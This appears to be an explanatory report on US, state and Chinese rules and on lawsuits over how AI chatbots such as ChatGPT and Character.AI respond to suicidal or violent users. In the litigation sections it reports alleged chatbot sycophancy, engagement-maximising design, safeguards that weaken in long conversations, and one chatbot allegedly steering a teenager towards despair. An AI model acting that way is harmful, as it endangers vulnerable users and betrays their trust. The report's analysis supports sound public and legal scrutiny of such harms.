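OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented to Axios on Transluce's findings. OpenAI called the results "encouraging progress" and said it had more work under way. Google said that Gemini "continues to improve". Anthropic said such reports show where its safeguards hold up and where they can improve, and pointed to its training and its crisis classifiers. In the statements Axios quoted, no company addressed the fiction or the farewell notes, or promised a specific change.

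Meta disputed whether the earlier Common Sense Media test was still relevant, saying it came before "important updates to make AI safer for teens", according to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. That may be true, but companies replace their models so often that they can say something similar about almost any outside test. Three of the models in DistressBench had gone offline before Rein and colleagues could run their follow-up experiment. Researchers would need to repeat the same test on each new release to check such a claim. Transluce plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026, which would let others do this without waiting for a new study.

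## What laws, regulators and courts require

In the test by Nepal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 usually stopped referring a suicidal user to outside help after the user refused once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never stopped. Neither pattern clearly breaks American law. State legislators have concentrated on making companies offer an initial referral, and have left most later decisions to the companies. Lawsuits by bereaved families could change that, because they challenge how chatbots behave over months of conversation.

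### California's companion chatbot law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The law exempts bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. It also exempts simple voice-controlled speakers and video-game characters that cannot discuss mental health.

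ChatGPT probably falls within this definition. Many people use it for work, but the exemption covers only bots used solely for work, and OpenAI's own figures show that some users are emotionally attached to ChatGPT. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns in *California Companion Chatbot Bill* that the law could cover chatbots not designed purely for social purposes.

The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to people in California. A small company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's model therefore needs its own crisis protocol, even though OpenAI trained the model that writes the replies.

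An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

The law does not define "expresses". Companies could disagree about whether the man with the job applications expressed a suicidal thought when he wrote that everyone would have it easier without him. The law is also unclear about how often the notice must appear. A strict reader could argue that every new expression of suicidal thoughts requires another notice, so a chatbot that dropped the subject after one refusal would break the law if the user kept talking about suicide. The company could reply that it had already given the notice.

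When operators know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. This gives operators a reason not to find out users' ages, since they can avoid these duties if they don't know them.

From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will post the data online. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law does not require them to report how many cases those methods miss.

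Operators must describe in the report their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions", a requirement that could encourage bad practice. Legislators presumably meant responses that encourage suicide, but the literal wording also covers a chatbot that asks about suicide out of concern, as gatekeeper training recommends. A cautious legal department could use this wording to argue for a chatbot that gives a phone number and avoids the subject.

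An earlier draft would instead have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The second count would have combined cases where a chatbot suggested suicide with cases where it asked about it, so dropping it mattered less than dropping the independent audits. Legislators replaced the audits with self-reporting. The bill lost some supporters because of this and other changes, according to a later analysis by the Legislature.

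Anyone who suffers an injury because an operator violated SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law does not define a single violation, so if an app failed to show the notice in 20 separate conversations, a user might claim $20,000 or only $1,000. Complying with SB 243 does not protect a company from other claims, because its duties add to those under other laws.

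### New York, other states and China

New York's law is older and its definition is narrower. It has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (State of New York, 2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems that companies mainly design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

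OpenAI would have a better argument that ChatGPT falls outside this law than outside California's. A developer could also try to avoid the definition by training its chatbot never to bring up feelings. That might reduce emotional reliance, but it could also make the chatbot less likely to ask a withdrawn user how they are.

Operators covered by New York's law must make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer users to a crisis service when they detect either. The definition of self-harm includes injury without any wish to die. Users cannot sue, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation, or about $5.5 million for a full year. The money goes to a suicide prevention fund. A penalty of that size could ruin a small companion app, but OpenAI could easily afford it.

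| Decision | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to refer a user to help | Required if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Required if the operator detects them |
| Referral threshold | Left to the company, which must use evidence-based methods | Left to the company, which must make reasonable efforts |
| Tone, and whether to ask about suicide | No specific rule | No specific rule |
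| What to do after a refused referral | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Whether to tell a relative or the police | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | If users could be misled, and every three hours for known minors | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours for everyone |
| Publishing the crisis protocol | Required | Not required |
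| Who can enforce the law | Injured users | The attorney general |

New York's "reasonable efforts" standard is vaguer than a numerical threshold, but it could become stricter over time without an amendment. If several companies showed that a better detector was affordable, a company that kept using a poor one would find it harder to call its efforts reasonable. But the attorney general would need to know how well the detectors work, and New York does not require companies to publish that.

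By Hanson's count, nearly a dozen states now require detection and referral, so crisis referral is close to a legal minimum for companion apps in much of the United States. These laws have done much less to settle what makes a good reply.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like chatbots. Under the draft, a person would take over the conversation if a user clearly stated an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, and the company would contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also have barred companies from making it a design goal to replace human relationships.

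The Chinese draft addresses the biggest gap in the American laws, because a person who takes over from the chatbot can assess the danger and respond to a refusal. The requirement would be very hard to meet at ChatGPT's size, where it could apply to more than a million people a week. Like compulsory reports to the police, it might also deter some adults from confiding in a chatbot.

### What federal regulators have done

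In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. The FTC asked how the companies test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers, and how they make money from engagement. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the orders themselves did not change how chatbots reply.

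The FTC later began investigating possible violations. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation covers more than conversations about suicide.

The FTC can act against deceptive claims, which strengthens California's requirement that companies publish their crisis protocols. If a company does not follow its published protocol, the FTC could treat the protocol as a false promise. This may be one reason companies include so few numbers in their protocols, since a vague protocol is harder to violate than a precise one.

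The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. A company that sold a chatbot as a treatment for depression would have to show the FDA that the chatbot was safe and effective, but a company that sells a general assistant usually does not, even if many people use it to cope with depression. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI, the agency had not authorised any.

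The FDA's approach depends more on what a company claims about its product than on how people use it. Anthropic's statement that Claude is no substitute for professional care is good advice, but such statements also help keep a product outside medical regulation. As a result, the chatbots that receive the most crisis disclosures may face less scrutiny than a small app that a clinic prescribes.

### What the families have to prove

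Before September 2026, people had filed more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms, by Bond's count for NPR. Most concern ChatGPT. The plaintiffs generally rely on three legal theories developed for ordinary products and accidents.

In a design defect claim, the family argues that the chatbot's design made it unreasonably dangerous, and usually that a safer design was possible. In a strict liability claim, the family does not have to show that the company was careless. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the company did not tell users about a danger that they would not ordinarily recognise and that the company knew, or should have known, about. To prove negligence, the family must show that the company owed someone a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result.

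Events already on the public record could support all three types of claim. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o could support a design claim. In August 2025, the company disclosed that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. If it had known this for some time, the disclosure could support a failure-to-warn claim by someone harmed earlier. OpenAI's decision to launch a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 despite testers' doubts could support a negligence claim by someone who used that version.

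The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025. One concerns Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that his parents allege ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o.

In a memorandum attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers list the features they consider defective, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, constant availability, and an "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement".

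Some of these features also serve as safeguards. ChatGPT needs to carry information between conversations to detect a danger that develops over a week, and under OpenAI's Model Spec, it was supposed to stay in conversations about suicidal feelings. A jury could still fault how OpenAI used these features, since remembering a warning sign for a limited time is different from using a user's secrets to make the chatbot seem like a close friend. But if juries treated memory or long conversations as defects in themselves, companies might respond with hard stops, which many clinicians oppose.

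The safer-design argument faces a technical difficulty because developers cannot trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out. The article also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how opaque these systems are. This opacity makes it hard to identify the faulty part, but a family can still compare whole models, as OpenAI did when it reported that GPT-5 gave fewer poor replies in emergencies than GPT-4o. The harder question is whether OpenAI could have built the safer model when the person died.

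Tech Justice Law (2026), formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, announced three new suits in October that include claims of manslaughter and deliberately encouraging suicide. These claims will be harder to prove than negligence. California's penal code makes aiding a suicide a crime only if it is deliberate, and evidence that a company trained its model carelessly does not show that it intended anyone to die.

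### How the companies defend themselves

OpenAI's main defence in the Raine case is causation. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said Adam Raine had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. This is relevant because he might have died without ChatGPT, but it does not decide the case, since a product can make an existing danger worse. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and it can be one even if the harm had other causes.

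One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. According to Tech Justice Law, he had no history of mental health problems. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. If the evidence supports these claims, OpenAI could not point to earlier suicidal thoughts, as it does in the Raine case. It could still argue that a few months of chat logs cannot show everything that was happening in a teenager's life.

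OpenAI also argues that Adam Raine broke its terms of use. This is a weak defence for a product that so many people in crisis use. Courts often expect manufacturers to plan for misuse they can foresee. OpenAI says it had been training its models to respond to suicidal users since early 2023, so it had reason to expect that such users would write to ChatGPT. The terms would matter more if Raine had deliberately bypassed a safeguard that would otherwise have worked.

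The referrals are a better defence. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes the filing in which OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused many of his queries about self-harm and directed him to help more than 100 times. A jury could credit OpenAI for these repeated referrals, or it could conclude that they gave the company more than 100 signs that referrals were not working. California law did not specify what the company had to do next, so the jury would have to decide what was reasonable.

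When Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued Character.AI in a Florida federal court, the company argued that its chatbot is a service, to which strict product liability would not apply. The judge treated the chatbot as a product for Garcia's claims because they concerned specific design features. OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings. The National Law Review notes that courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products or services, and have sometimes assessed each feature separately.

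The company also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The judge let it assert its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. If courts eventually decide that a chatbot's replies are protected, companies could also use that argument to challenge laws that dictate what a chatbot tells suicidal users. A law requiring a helpline number would probably be easier to defend than one regulating tone.

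AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model generates the reply. The families have tried to avoid this defense by suing over design features instead of individual messages.

The judge in Garcia's case also allowed claims against Google to continue. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the court accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into the app and supplied essential infrastructure. SB 243 puts its duties on the operator, but under this ruling the company behind the model may also be liable for a badly designed app. A developer that only sells access to its model is less likely to be liable than one as closely involved as Google allegedly was.

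### Whether OpenAI had to warn anyone

The suits over shootings raise a different issue, because the people harmed were not using ChatGPT. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, victims and their families sued OpenAI for not telling the police about the account it had banned in June 2025.

On 7 December 2026, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss those suits. Bot Mutiny, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the company denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. California's highest court established that duty in 1976. OpenAI has good reason to resist a simple comparison, because a therapist has years of training and one patient in the room. But OpenAI's staff had read the conversations and considered a referral, so the company differs from one that merely stores messages.

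OpenAI also disputes the allegation that its updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to obtain. It says the shooter complained about the newer versions and wrote that she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If so, the updates made ChatGPT less useful to her, but they may also have led her to switch to another company's product, whose staff would not have known about the earlier ban.

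In a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, Law360 reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow of one victim answered that free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Together, these cases could create bad incentives. If a company is liable only for dangers it knows about, it can reduce its risk by monitoring fewer conversations. If courts instead hold it responsible for dangers it should have found, it has a reason to look for them, but also to report people on weak evidence. New York's detection requirement helps with the first problem in conversations about suicide, because companion apps there must check for it. Neither New York's law nor California's has an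 equivalent requirement for violence against others.

### Where the cases stand

| Case | Latest step |
|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI and Google | Settled, after the judge let most claims proceed in 2025 |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, including Raine | Judge approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August 2026 |
| Lyons against OpenAI, over a murder-suicide | Judge refused to pause the case in April 2026 |
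| Kentucky against Character.AI | Filed in 2026 |
| Florida against OpenAI and Altman | Filed in June 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, and a victim's widow disputed its free-speech defence |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them in December 2026 |

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families but did not publish the terms. The 2025 ruling was an early decision about whether the case could proceed, and because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

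On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve California cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, known as JCCP 5431, which allows one judge to handle their shared evidence and legal arguments. OpenAI supported the grouping, while Matthew Raine and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. The order also paused the cases, including the Raines' case, which was the oldest, until the court had assigned a judge to run them.

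The court was still organising the lawyers six months later, when Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By then, the litigation also included claims against Microsoft. Tech Justice Law expects its three October suits to join the proceeding.

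A few related cases are proceeding separately. In April, a federal judge let Emily Lyons's suit over a murder-suicide continue despite a similar case in state court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes the judge as doubting that the state case would resolve all of her claims. OpenAI may therefore have to defend similar conduct before multiple judges, who could disagree.

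States are suing too. Kentucky's case against Character.AI was the first by a state against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Kentucky alleges that human-like design and weak safeguards harmed minors, in breach of consumer protection and privacy laws. Florida is suing OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, instead of warning that it could be dangerous. Misleading marketing could be easier to prove than a family's claim, because a state may not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

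OpenAI first contested where the Tumbler Ridge cases should be heard. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company filed dozens of motions in September arguing that the suits belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. OpenAI wrote that the province's interest in the tragedy "far outweighs" California's interest in regulating local companies. The argument about witnesses is reasonable for the shooting itself, but OpenAI made the decision not to call the police. British Columbia has also chosen to sue the company in California.

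None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT is defective, whether it caused a death, or how it should have replied.

### Whether liability makes companies more open

Plaintiffs can use a company's published rules against it, as the Raines did with the Model Spec.

The rules of evidence make this problem worse for some documents. California's Evidence Code generally stops plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence, but the state's highest court decided in 1974 that this protection does not extend to strict liability for defective products. Plaintiffs in the coordinated cases could therefore try to use OpenAI's October 2025 guidance on indirect signs of suicide risk as evidence that a safer design had been possible earlier. The protection would not cover the changes of May 2024 and February 2025, even in negligence claims, because OpenAI made them before Adam Raine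 died.

Failure-to-warn claims, by contrast, encourage companies to disclose risks. A company that tells users plainly that its safeguards weaken in long conversations has a better defence if someone is harmed later. The warning may still help the legal claims of people harmed before it appeared. Companies therefore have a reason to disclose new problems quickly, but also to stay quiet about problems they have known about for years.

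Once a case is under way, the families' lawyers will want the taxonomies, launch approvals and staff messages that OpenAI keeps private. Much of this material may stay confidential between the parties, and a settlement can keep it from being presented at a public trial. The Character.AI settlement may have been right for the families, but it meant that no jury ruled publicly on the company's decisions.

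Judges can make some of the record public. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations sealed. She found that the company had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access, CP24 reports. She allowed narrow redactions, including of operational guidance on weapons. The parties still had to negotiate over the complete logs, according to Bot Mutiny.

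OpenAI had argued that a US law on the privacy of electronic communications prevented disclosure. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling does not bind other judges, but companies can no longer assume that citing users' privacy in general terms will keep chat logs out of public view.

The Raine case shows why privacy is still a concern. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it had filed the transcripts under seal and limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly. It nevertheless included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances" in its response. His family later chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. OpenAI described a dead teenager's troubles in its own defence, so it has a weak claim to be protecting him by withholding the rest, especially when his parents want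 more of it released.

OpenAI's counts of referrals for Adam Raine and the Tumbler Ridge shooter help its defence. It has no similar reason to publish how often ChatGPT fails to give referrals across all users. Liability therefore seems to encourage companies to give warnings and publish favourable statistics, but to discourage them from being open about error rates, internal disagreements and their reasons for changing a rule.

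Legislators could require every large operator to publish its crisis detector's error rate, measured in the same way, so that no company has to disclose first. They could also limit the use of those figures in court in return for independent audits. A comparable 2005 federal law lets American hospitals report errors to patient safety organisations while keeping most of those reports out of lawsuits. Chatbot companies would need a more public version, because the hospital reports are largely confidential. The protection should cover only the reported figures, so that families could still obtain a company's internal messages and ask a jury to judge its decisions.
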